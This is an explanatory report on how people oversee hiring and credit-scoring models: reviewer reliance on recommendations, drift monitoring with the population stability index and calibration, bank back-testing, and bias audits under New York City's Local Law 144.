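A reviewer can also miss errors because she has stopped looking for them. In the mathematical model behind Dell'Acqua's experiment, a recruiter can accept a recommendation or make an effort and learn the truth. She makes the effort only if the chance of an error is high enough to justify it. If her threshold is 10%, she will check the recommendations of a predictive model that is wrong 15% of the time, and her decisions will all be correct. She will accept the recommendations of a model that is wrong 8% of the time, so the more accurate model will lead to more wrong decisions.

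To test this, Dell'Acqua built job applications from the records of real people who had taken an international test of adult skills. He asked recruiters to select candidates for their mathematical ability, and could check every decision because he knew the candidates' scores. One group worked without recommendations. The others received recommendations from a model that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate their model was. Recruiters with the 85% model accepted more recommendations than those with the 75% model and spent less time on each application. Their decisions were also less accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only when Dell'Acqua weighted each decision by the recruiter's confidence in it.

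Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time on their own, 75.4% with the weaker model and 74.4% with the stronger one. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the stronger model would have been right 85% of the time. Collins concludes that the recruiters intervened too much, so "falling asleep" may be the wrong diagnosis.

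The imaginary reviewer with a d′ of 1.1 helps to explain these numbers. If she overruled 60% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones, 75% of her final decisions would be right with the weaker model and 77% with the stronger. The recruiters' actual rates may have been different, but the calculation shows that a reviewer can lose most of a better model's advantage without becoming less attentive. Dell'Acqua's theory also assumes that a reviewer who makes the effort will find the right answer, but recruiters who worked alone got more than a quarter of their decisions wrong.

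Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more confident about the difference in time and effort. He also notes that the instructions described the stronger model more favorably, so the recruiters may have responded to the description as much as to the percentage. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people spend less time checking a model they believe to be better, but weak evidence that a deployer should buy a worse one.

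### More balanced lists at a Danish job portal

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, seem to have corrected some of a model's bias during their ordinary work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* covers 58,765 vacancies they handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a recommender listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could go through the list or skip it, and then search the database themselves. They usually contacted 15 to 25 people. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from the recruiters.

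The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted, much as a bias audit calculates an impact ratio. A ratio of 1 means that recruiters contacted women and men at the same rate.

| How candidates reached the list | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiter skipped the recommendations and searched | 0.81 |
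| Recruiter checked the recommendations and also searched | 0.85 |
| – candidates taken from the recommendations | 0.79 |
| – candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used both methods produced the most balanced lists. Vacancies with more balanced lists drew very slightly more positive replies, so there was no sign that balance put candidates off. But Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs, so the study can't show whether the recruiters contacted the best people. The ratio also compares women and men across the whole database, whatever their qualifications for the vacancy.

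The advantage of combining the two methods over searching alone is uncertain, because recruiters chose which vacancies to check the recommendations for, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The two sets of vacancies probably differed from the start. The recommender's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they didn't check it. That gap of 0.03 existed before recruiters chose any candidates, and the gap between the recruiters' final lists was only 0.04. The mix of vacancies could therefore explain much of the benefit of combining the two methods, but it can't easily explain the larger gap between the recommender alone and the recruiters who checked it.

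### Why the results differ

The recruiters at Jobindex couldn't see who was a woman, so they could not have noticed discrimination directly. They chose people on other grounds, which happened to favour men less than the recommender's did. The researchers suspect that the recommender had learned from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photos. Participants in the other two bias experiments saw gender, nationality or signs of race on every application, so they could act on their own preferences or copy the model's.

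Recruiters at Jobindex could also search for candidates outside the recommendations. The candidates they took from the recommendations had a ratio of 0.79, slightly worse than the 0.81 recruiters achieved when they ignored the list. The whole advantage of the combined method came from the candidates they found afterwards. Participants who must pick three of five CVs, or one of two applicants, can reject a recommendation but can't search for someone better.

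This freedom matters less if a model has already shaped the search. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI such as ChatGPT. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but they also used the software to define job requirements, draw up interview criteria and summarise what candidates had said. If a recruiter checks a recommendation against a summary from the same system, the two may agree because both leave out the same fact. The interviews can't show how often this happens, and the 22 recruiters may be unusual, since the researchers approached 560 people to find them.

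Jobindex's recruiters also used the same recommender in their work for up to 27 months, whereas people in the experiments made between 4 and 44 decisions about candidates whom nobody was going to hire. The lists the recruiters produced with it became more balanced over that time, and the researchers suggest that the recruiters were learning its strengths and weaknesses. Professional experience alone doesn't explain the difference in results, because the Joint Research Centre and Dell'Acqua also studied professionals.

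How much the candidates differed probably mattered too. Recommendations had their strongest effect in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, where nothing else separated the four serious candidates. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, applicants varied in age, education, income and interview score, and participants had their own views about each. A model's bias may therefore do the most damage among nearly equal candidates, where a reviewer has the least reason to object.

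### Remedies and the evidence for them

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU's institutions on privacy, argues in *TechDispatch* (2025) that oversight needs careful design. There are several proposals for how to design it, and some have stronger evidence than others.

An explanation can raise a reviewer's sensitivity if it shows her something that distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones. The loan evaluators in the previous section improved when they spotted contradictions in a model's reasons. The Joint Research Centre's participants saw explanations that openly counted being male as an advantage, yet they followed the model as often as others followed the fair one. Everyone with a model saw explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have done worse without them. Wilson and colleagues describe the wider research as mixed, with results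 that often depend on the type of explanation. In one study they cite, explanations helped more when the task was difficult. An explanation also doesn't help reviewers notice a bias it doesn't reveal. If a model penalises career breaks, for instance, the reviewer may see "gap in employment" and never think of the mothers it affects.

A deployer can also ask the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the model's. Then she can't anchor on its answer, and she can look again at any case where they disagree. If a model is right 85% of the time, a recruiter is right 72% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 35% of cases, and those cases will contain 72% of the model's errors. But the model will still be right in 69% of the disagreements, so the recruiter should respond to them by looking for more evidence, not by automatically overruling the model.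 If both have the same prejudice, they will agree on the discriminatory recommendations, and comparing their answers won't reveal the problem. None of the experiments described here tested the effect of the order of judgement. The savings-bank advisers in the previous section all judged each loan before they saw the model's rating, so there was no comparison group.

Seeded test errors are known mistakes that a deployer slips into the reviewer's queue. They let the deployer measure how often reviewers catch errors without knowing how refused applicants would have turned out. If the deployer also adds known good outputs, it can estimate both the catch rate h and the false-alarm rate f, and calculate d′ from them. A precise estimate of the catch rate requires many seeded errors. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50, her estimated catch rate is 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from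 about 46% to 74%. The errors must also resemble real ones, and someone has to remove them before they affect an applicant.

Researchers already use similar checks on the people they study. Wilson and colleagues included an unqualified candidate as a check, and participants chose him in 345 of 2,300 decisions (15%), even though the model never recommended him. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, 19 of the 181 recruiters failed a simple attention check. Such tests can reveal that a reviewer isn't paying attention, but these experiments didn't examine whether people pay more attention when they know that tests are coming.

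There is some tentative evidence for training. In half of Wilson and colleagues' design, participants took an implicit association test before the hiring task. This test, which some employers use in training on unconscious bias, measures how quickly people link racial groups with ideas such as high status. Taking it first seemed to shift choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, and participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices. The researchers suggest that any reminder of stereotypes might work as well. The result also doesn't show how long the effect would last in an office.

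Telling the Joint Research Centre's participants about a model's bias did not make them follow the model less. In the interviews, they asked for clearer guidance on when to override it and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which presents the Commission's interpretation of the experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. This is sensible because reviewers who get no feedback can't learn which of their suspicions to trust, but the experiment didn't test the recommendation.

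Limits on caseload would give reviewers more time for each decision. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee a system that marked students' tests, with 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks and on the kinds of answer that the system handled badly. A deployer with too few reviewers could do the same if it also checked a sample of the cases where the model was confident, since nobody would otherwise find mistakes in them.

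The evidence that overwork makes reviewers miss bias is indirect. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and the researchers think this may explain why the balance of the lists varied from month to month, but they didn't compare busy months with quiet ones. Wilson and colleagues gave everybody the same four minutes, so they couldn't compare time limits either. More time also doesn't guarantee more checking. Dell'Acqua hired each recruiter for an hour to assess 44 applications, or about 80 seconds each, and those with the stronger model used less of that time than those with the weaker one.

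## Monitoring a model's predictions after deployment

A reviewer who checks one application at a time can't tell that this year's applicants are riskier than last year's, or that borrowers the model rates at a 10% risk of default are defaulting 15% of the time. To find problems like these, a deployer has to monitor the model, which means repeatedly measuring its inputs, its outputs and the actual outcomes.

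Monitoring mostly means looking for drift, a change over time in the cases a model receives or in how its inputs relate to outcomes. If a lender starts advertising to students, its applicants change, although a student with a given income and debts may be as risky as before. In a recession, applications may look the same while more borrowers default. The lender can detect the change in applicants as soon as they apply, but it can't be sure of the change in risk until borrowers miss payments.

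### From baseline to alarm

Suppose the lender whose model flags 1,300 of every 10,000 applicants gets 10,000 applications a month. Before using the model, the lender records a baseline: the usual range of each input, the spread of scores, the 13% share of applicants flagged and the default rate it expects in each band of scores. Every month it compares the new inputs with the baseline. If incomes are suddenly missing from a third of the applications, someone may have redesigned the form. It then compares the outputs, such as the share of applicants flagged. When a month's loans have had time to default, the lender compares predicted defaults with actual ones. If the gap exceeds a limit set in advance, it raises an alarm, which is useful only if somebody has a duty to act on it.

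American bank supervisors recommend two kinds of check. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a letter from 2011, describes "ongoing monitoring" for changes in clients, products or markets, and "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with real results. Both also apply to models that a bank buys from a vendor. The guidance sets no timetable for either check, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from its recommendations.

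A model's inputs can change even when the people it scores have not. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and looks up everybody's record for marketing, everyone gains an enquiry and many people's scores get worse, although nobody's finances have changed.

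### The population stability index

Banks usually measure changes in inputs and scores with the population stability index, or PSI. The lender divides the scores into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band now (the actual share) with the share when it built the model (the expected share). The index is the sum over all bands of

(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share),

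where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the shares in three bands move from 20%, 50% and 30% to 30%, 50% and 20%.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.08 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. By custom, analysts take no action if the PSI is below 0.1, investigate if it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and may rebuild the model if it is higher. The lender in the table would therefore do nothing. But if 12% of borrowers in the low band default, 4% in the middle and 2% in the high band, the expected default rate has risen by a fifth, from 5% to 6%. The PSI doesn't measure whether the lender can afford the extra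 defaults.

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the limits to an example in Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. Lewis did not connect them to any particular size of shift or allow for the number of cases. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people apply these limits without regard to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

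The number of cases matters because a small sample differs from the baseline even when nothing has changed. The average PSI is then roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of cases. With ten bands and 50 cases, it is about 0.18, which is above the limit for an investigation. With 10,000 cases, it is about 0.001. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases with ten bands and no real change, and the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of them. In *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020) simulated a million unchanged samples at each of four sizes, from 1,000 to a million cases, and the PSI never reached 0.1.

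For a large lender, a PSI above 0.1 almost certainly reflects a real change, though not necessarily an important one. Raising an alarm at any statistically significant change would be worse. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that with 100,000 customers, a standard test rejects the hypothesis of stability when the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. A fixed limit on the size of a change is reasonable, but nobody has shown that 0.1 and 0.25 are the right limits.

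The result also depends on how the lender draws the bands. In an example from du Pisanie and Visagie, ten bands that should each hold 10% of customers alternately hold 5% and 15%. The PSI is 0.275, high enough for the model to fail the check. If the lender merges each pair of neighbouring bands, every new band holds the expected 20% and the PSI falls to zero. The PSI is infinite if a band that was empty at the baseline now holds even one customer.

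Potgieter and colleagues propose that a bank first decide the largest change it can tolerate in any one band, such as five percentage points, and then use the number of cases to calculate how large an observed change would show that the true change exceeds that limit. The ten-point moves in two bands in the table above would set off an alarm with 10,000 applicants, but could easily be chance with 50. The bank can choose the limit by working out how much a shift would alter its overall default rate.

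### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the borrowers it puts at a 5% risk, about 5% should default. If a lender takes on 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5% over twelve months, it should expect five defaults. Even if the model is accurate, there is about a 6% chance of nine or more. With 10,000 customers and 500 expected defaults, even 600 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Both calculations assume that borrowers default independently of one another, which isn't true in a recession.

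The lender should compare predictions with outcomes within each score band as well as overall, since predictions that are too high for some borrowers and too low for others can average out. It also needs to check calibration separately from ranking, because a model can still rank riskier borrowers below safer ones after its probabilities have become badly wrong.

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues trained three types of model on 2013 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, and tested them on its 2016 loans. The best model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 65% of the time in 2013 and 66% in 2016, so a lender who monitored only the ranking would have seen no problem. But the default rate in the data had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the models' probabilities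 were off by 7–8 percentage points on average. If everyone's odds of default rose in the same proportion, a borrower to whom the model gave a 10% risk had a true risk of about 15%. A lender that priced loans by those probabilities would have charged too little.

Raising all the predictions with a single adjustment removed 64–93% of the error. Shoeibi and colleagues needed the 2016 outcomes to calculate that adjustment, so a lender could not have made it at the time. They also cannot say why the default rate rose. Part of the apparent drift could come from how the loans were selected, because the dataset includes only those that had already been repaid or had defaulted. A loan can default within months but may take years to repay, so the recent loans may include too many defaults.

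Their test could also have missed smaller changes. When they artificially changed how two of the inputs related to default, only the largest change, which altered 9% of the outcomes, stood out clearly, and only for one of the three model types.

### Back-testing at banks

Back-testing compares a model's past forecasts with what then happened. Bank supervisors apply a precise version of it to trading losses. A bank's 99% value-at-risk is the loss that, according to its model, it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Supervisors call the days when losses exceed this figure exceptions. An accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, sorts models into a green zone (0–4 exceptions), an amber zone (5–9) and a red zone (10 or more). The table gives the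 chance of each result, calculated from the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Days on which losses really exceed the forecast | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model therefore has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone, while a model whose forecasts fail twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of staying in it. The Basel Committee introduced the test in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), where it calculated that if trading results follow a bell curve, the correct risk figure is nearly 25% higher than one that fails on 3% of days.

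Any single cut-off that caught most bad models would also reject many good ones, so the committee made the penalty gradual. A bank's required capital is its risk figure times a multiplier, which rises from 1.50 in the green zone to 1.70 at five exceptions and 2.00 at ten. In the amber zone, the supervisor should invite the bank to explain its results before the supervisor takes action.

A bank's daily profit may include fees unrelated to the forecast, which could hide exceptions. The bank therefore has to count exceptions twice, once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had if it had left its positions unchanged overnight, and use the higher count. The probabilities in the table assume that exceptions on different days are independent, but bad days tend to cluster in a financial crisis. Even so, the Basel zones have a much firmer basis than the PSI limits, because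 the committee calculated how often the zones would be wrong before choosing them.

### The wait for outcomes

A trading desk learns within a day whether its forecast failed. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), outcomes take 30–180 days to arrive in fraud detection and 12–36 months in consumer credit. A lender that approves 8,700 of 10,000 applications each month will make more than 100,000 loans before the first month's loans have a full year of results.

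One remedy is a proxy outcome, an early sign that stands in for the final result. A lender can count the borrowers who miss their first payment and use older loans to estimate how many of them will eventually default. This works only while the link between missed first payments and default stays the same. If the lender starts offering payment holidays, fewer borrowers will miss their first payment even if the loans are just as likely to default.

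*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) lists seven kinds of early evidence, including shifts in inputs and scores, the model's own uncertainty, disagreement between models, and operational signs such as complaints and overrides. Each can mislead. For example, complaints may rise because of a new policy, and two models trained on the same old data may agree on the same wrong answer. Operators can also estimate a model's accuracy from its own probabilities, assuming they are calibrated, but drift can destroy the calibration and make the estimate too optimistic.

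To test three of these signals (scores, inputs and uncertainty), Solozobov introduced drift into a dataset of 590,540 online card payments. The combined monitor detected every change in the inputs, but none of the cases where only the relationship between inputs and fraud changed. More data would not have helped, because the model's scores look the same when its inputs do. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a similar failure in which a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while none of the monitors that worked without outcomes gave a reliable signal. A monitor that directly measured precision detected the fall quickly when outcomes were available immediately, but when they were delayed by months or years, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

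Monitors can also raise too many alarms. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared daily batches of census records with a baseline for 30 days during which nothing changed. With 50 records a day and a limit of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on about 12 days, and with 300 or more on none. Staff who get a false alarm every day will soon ignore the real ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions, averaged fewer than one false alarm over the 30 days at every batch size. That seems too few, because testing 14 inputs a day at the usual 5% level should produce a false alarm on about half the days, unless an alarm requires several inputs to shift at once.

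Recent research tries to separate harmful drift from harmless changes. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models that learn from a table of examples without retraining. The method briefly adjusts a copy of the model to contradict the original's predictions on new cases while still getting a set of older cases right. This is hard when the new cases resemble the old ones, so if it is unusually easy, the new cases probably differ in a way that matters. Across 14 datasets, the method detected harmful shifts at least as well as the alternatives and raised fewer false alarms over harmless ones. But Nguyen and colleagues' proof that it works covers only extreme shifts, and none of the ten datasets they checked met its conditions.

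*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), from American Express, adapts statistical process control, which factories use to spot faulty production, to very large datasets without outcomes. Such methods can give a lender an earlier reason to investigate, but they can't confirm that a model still works. A bank can check a fraud model early by investigating a sample of recent payments, whereas a lender may have to wait up to three years to learn whether a three-year loan will be repaid.

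### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

However long a lender waits, it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. In the running example, the lender sees 150 defaults among 8,700 loans, a rate of 1.7%. If the model began to refuse another 1,000 good borrowers, the default rate would rise only to 1.9%. The lender might notice that it was making fewer loans, but its repayment records wouldn't show that the refusals were mistakes.

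Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that testing a model on accepted borrowers also makes it look better than it is, because the test leaves out the applicants the lender considered riskiest. The problem gets worse when underwriters override the model. If they refuse people because of court judgments that aren't in the model's data, accepted and refused applicants with identical data differ in a way that no analysis of those data can correct.

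Lenders use reject inference to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. In its simplest form, the lender applies a model built on accepted borrowers to refused applicants and treats its predictions as actual outcomes, which can reproduce the model's mistakes. Another version assumes that refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score, but someone has to guess how much riskier. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) noted that evidence for the value of such methods was scarce, partly because several studies had tested them only on accepted applicants.

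A better test requires the lender to approve some applicants at random. Lenders very rarely do this, but Kozodoi and colleagues had data from a small-loans company that had. They found that even their improved version of reject inference had only modest potential to improve the model. It was more useful to correct the evaluation, which they did by combining known outcomes with estimates for refused applicants to predict how the model would perform on all applicants. Using this prediction to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

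Random approvals cost the lender money and leave some borrowers with debts they can't repay. If the lender in the example approved 100 of the 1,300 flagged applicants at random, it could expect 27 to default and 73 to repay. If a default costs ten times the profit on a good loan, the experiment would cost about 3% of that month's profit. The lender would learn that between roughly 18% and 36% of flagged applicants default, which is enough to show that most flags are wrong but too wide a range to set a precise threshold. It could pool several months of results to narrow the range, or limit the experiment to small loans to reduce losses. The applicants must be a random sample, because if underwriters choose the ones who seem most promising, the results will make the refusals look more mistaken than they were.

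### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also change what it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought it made economic forecasting hopeless because people would react to any forecast they trusted. Later scholars answered that a forecaster can, in principle, find a prediction that comes true once people have reacted to it.

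*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that a bank's estimate of a client's risk affects the interest rate, which in turn affects the client's finances. Suppose a borrower's true risk of default is 4 percentage points plus half of whatever risk the model predicts, because a higher prediction means higher payments. If the model predicts 6%, the actual default rate will be 7%. If the lender then retrains the model to predict 7%, the default rate will rise to 7.5%. With repeated retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 8%. A calibration check would then show no error, although the model's predictions cause half of the risk.

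Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how much the predictions influence the data, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable. A good back-test result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems when the deployer acts on the forecasts.

Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome. If a lender phones borrowers whom the model considers likely to default and offers them a payment plan, fewer will default, and the model will appear to have overestimated their risk. Retraining on those results could make the model rate these borrowers as safe, and the lender might stop phoning them. To avoid this, the lender has to record what it did after each prediction. It can then compare the borrowers it phoned with similar ones it didn't, preferably a group it chose at random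 not to phone. People may also change their behavior without any action by the lender. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of customers who change their finances to get a better credit score, until the score no longer predicts what it used to.

### Outcomes in lending and hiring

Despite these problems, lenders can check a model's predictions more easily than employers can. A missed payment is a recorded fact, and the person who records it has no reason to care what the model predicted. An employer who wants to know whether a hiring model works must first decide what counts as a good employee, and often relies on a manager's rating.

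A manager's rating of a new employee is also a human judgement. A manager who knows that the model gave the employee a high score may rate her more generously or give her better work. If managers undervalue women, and the model has learned from their past ratings, its predictions will agree with their new ratings and it will appear well calibrated. An employer can reduce the scores' influence by hiding them from the managers who give the ratings, but this does not correct a bias that the model has learned from those managers.

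Employers can also use length of stay as a proxy, as the study of managers' hiring exceptions described earlier did. It is easy to record, but good employees may leave for better jobs while poor ones stay for years. Output per hour is closer to what an employer wants, but few jobs have output that can be counted this way. It makes sense to track several measures and investigate when they diverge, since a model that predicts managers' ratings but not output or retention may only be predicting whom managers like.

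Small samples are also a problem. A firm that hires 20 people a year for a job, each with an 80% predicted chance of success, should expect 16 successes. Even an accurate model would give it 13 or fewer about 9% of the time, so one disappointing year is little evidence against the model. Rejected candidates are even harder to learn about than refused borrowers, because a random hire costs far more than a small random loan. An employer could more cheaply interview a few randomly chosen low-ranked candidates, without telling the interviewers how they ranked. If the interviewers often want to hire them, the ranking is probably missing good people, although an interviewer's judgment, like a rating, is only an opinion of how well someone would do the job.

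## Bias audits of hiring tools

A bias audit of a hiring tool counts whom the tool picks to test whether its outputs differ between groups such as women and men. An employer can collect these counts within weeks, though it may take years to learn whether the tool picks good workers.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

An auditor starts by choosing a stage of the hiring process, because an employer may use one tool to rank CVs and another to score recorded interviews, and only one of them may be biased. The auditor needs the records of everyone who reached that stage, including those the tool rejected. She sorts these applicants into groups, usually by what they wrote on an optional form, and divides the number selected in each group by the group's total. She then compares these selection rates, and the employer or vendor publishes the results.

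Suppose a tool selects 48 of 400 women and 80 of 500 men for interview, or 12% and 16%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the women's ratio is 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, American enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so this tool fails the test. As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*, the rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil-rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

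The gap could still be due to chance. To check, the auditor divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

z = (0.16 − 0.12) ÷ √(0.142 × 0.858 × (1/400 + 1/500)) ≈ 1.7,

where 0.142 is the share of all 900 applicants whom the tool selected. The usual 5% significance test requires a z of at least 1.96. A tool that was equally likely to select women and men would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time, and four more women would have lifted the ratio above 0.8. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z would be 5.4 and chance would be a very poor explanation. A large employer can also pass the rule with a gap that is statistically significant. If its tool selects 14.4% of 4,000 women and 16% of 5,000 men, the ratio is 0.9 but z is 2.1.

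Selection rates alone don't explain why a hiring tool selects fewer women than men. Fewer of the women may have held a licence that the job requires. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* describes a measure called conditional demographic parity, which compares selection rates only among qualified candidates. This comparison is fairer to the employer, but it misses any bias in the qualifications themselves, such as a needless demand for ten unbroken years of experience.

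### What New York City requires

The main test of compulsory audits is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

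The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. It doesn't cover age or disability, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties. If a recruiter says she gives the score and a cover letter equal weight, the law doesn't cover the tool, and nobody outside the firm can easily check her claim.

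When a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. They work for Holistic AI, a firm that carries out these audits. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the men's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. About 45% of the women and 55% of the men will score above the median, and the published audit will show a pass with a ratio of 0.82. But an employer that interviews only the top 5% will interview 3.7% of the women and 6.3% of the men, a ratio of about 0.6.

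Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer selects 10 of 100 women and 40 of 200 men, while another selects 240 of 400 women and 120 of 200 men. Women's impact ratio is 0.5 at the first employer, but together the two employers select 50% of women and 40% of men. The first employer could post the pooled audit and appear to favour women.

### How many employers published, and what

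For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The researchers sampled from a list to which they had added employers whose audits they already knew about, which probably raised the rate.

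A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use such a tool or may have decided that its tool is outside the law's definition. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public can't tell whether an employer has complied. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also describes employers that stopped using the tools because of the law.

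Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations and containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report estimated that more than 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software, though the law doesn't cover all such software. The law requires yearly audits, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024.

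In the reports collected for *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. These results are closer than they look, because a complete audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If low ratios occurred at the *Null Compliance* rate and were scattered at random, about four in ten complete audits would contain at least one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons that involved race.

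Published audit results may make hiring tools as a whole look fairer than they are. In interviews for a companion study to *Null Compliance*, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, broke the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. An employer has a good reason to withhold a poor result, since posting a low ratio could help someone sue it, while the fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year.

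The published ratios are uncertain because many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose another 100 people had applied to the employer in the first example without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.85. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They admit that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

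A few audits were barely based on real applicants. The law lets employers with too few records use "test data", and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one case, the auditor's scores came from a random-number generator. When reports pooled data from several employers, a reader usually couldn't tell how much came from the employer named on the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, for example, posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain results from the same analyses.

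### Enforcement

In December 2025, after an audit, the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

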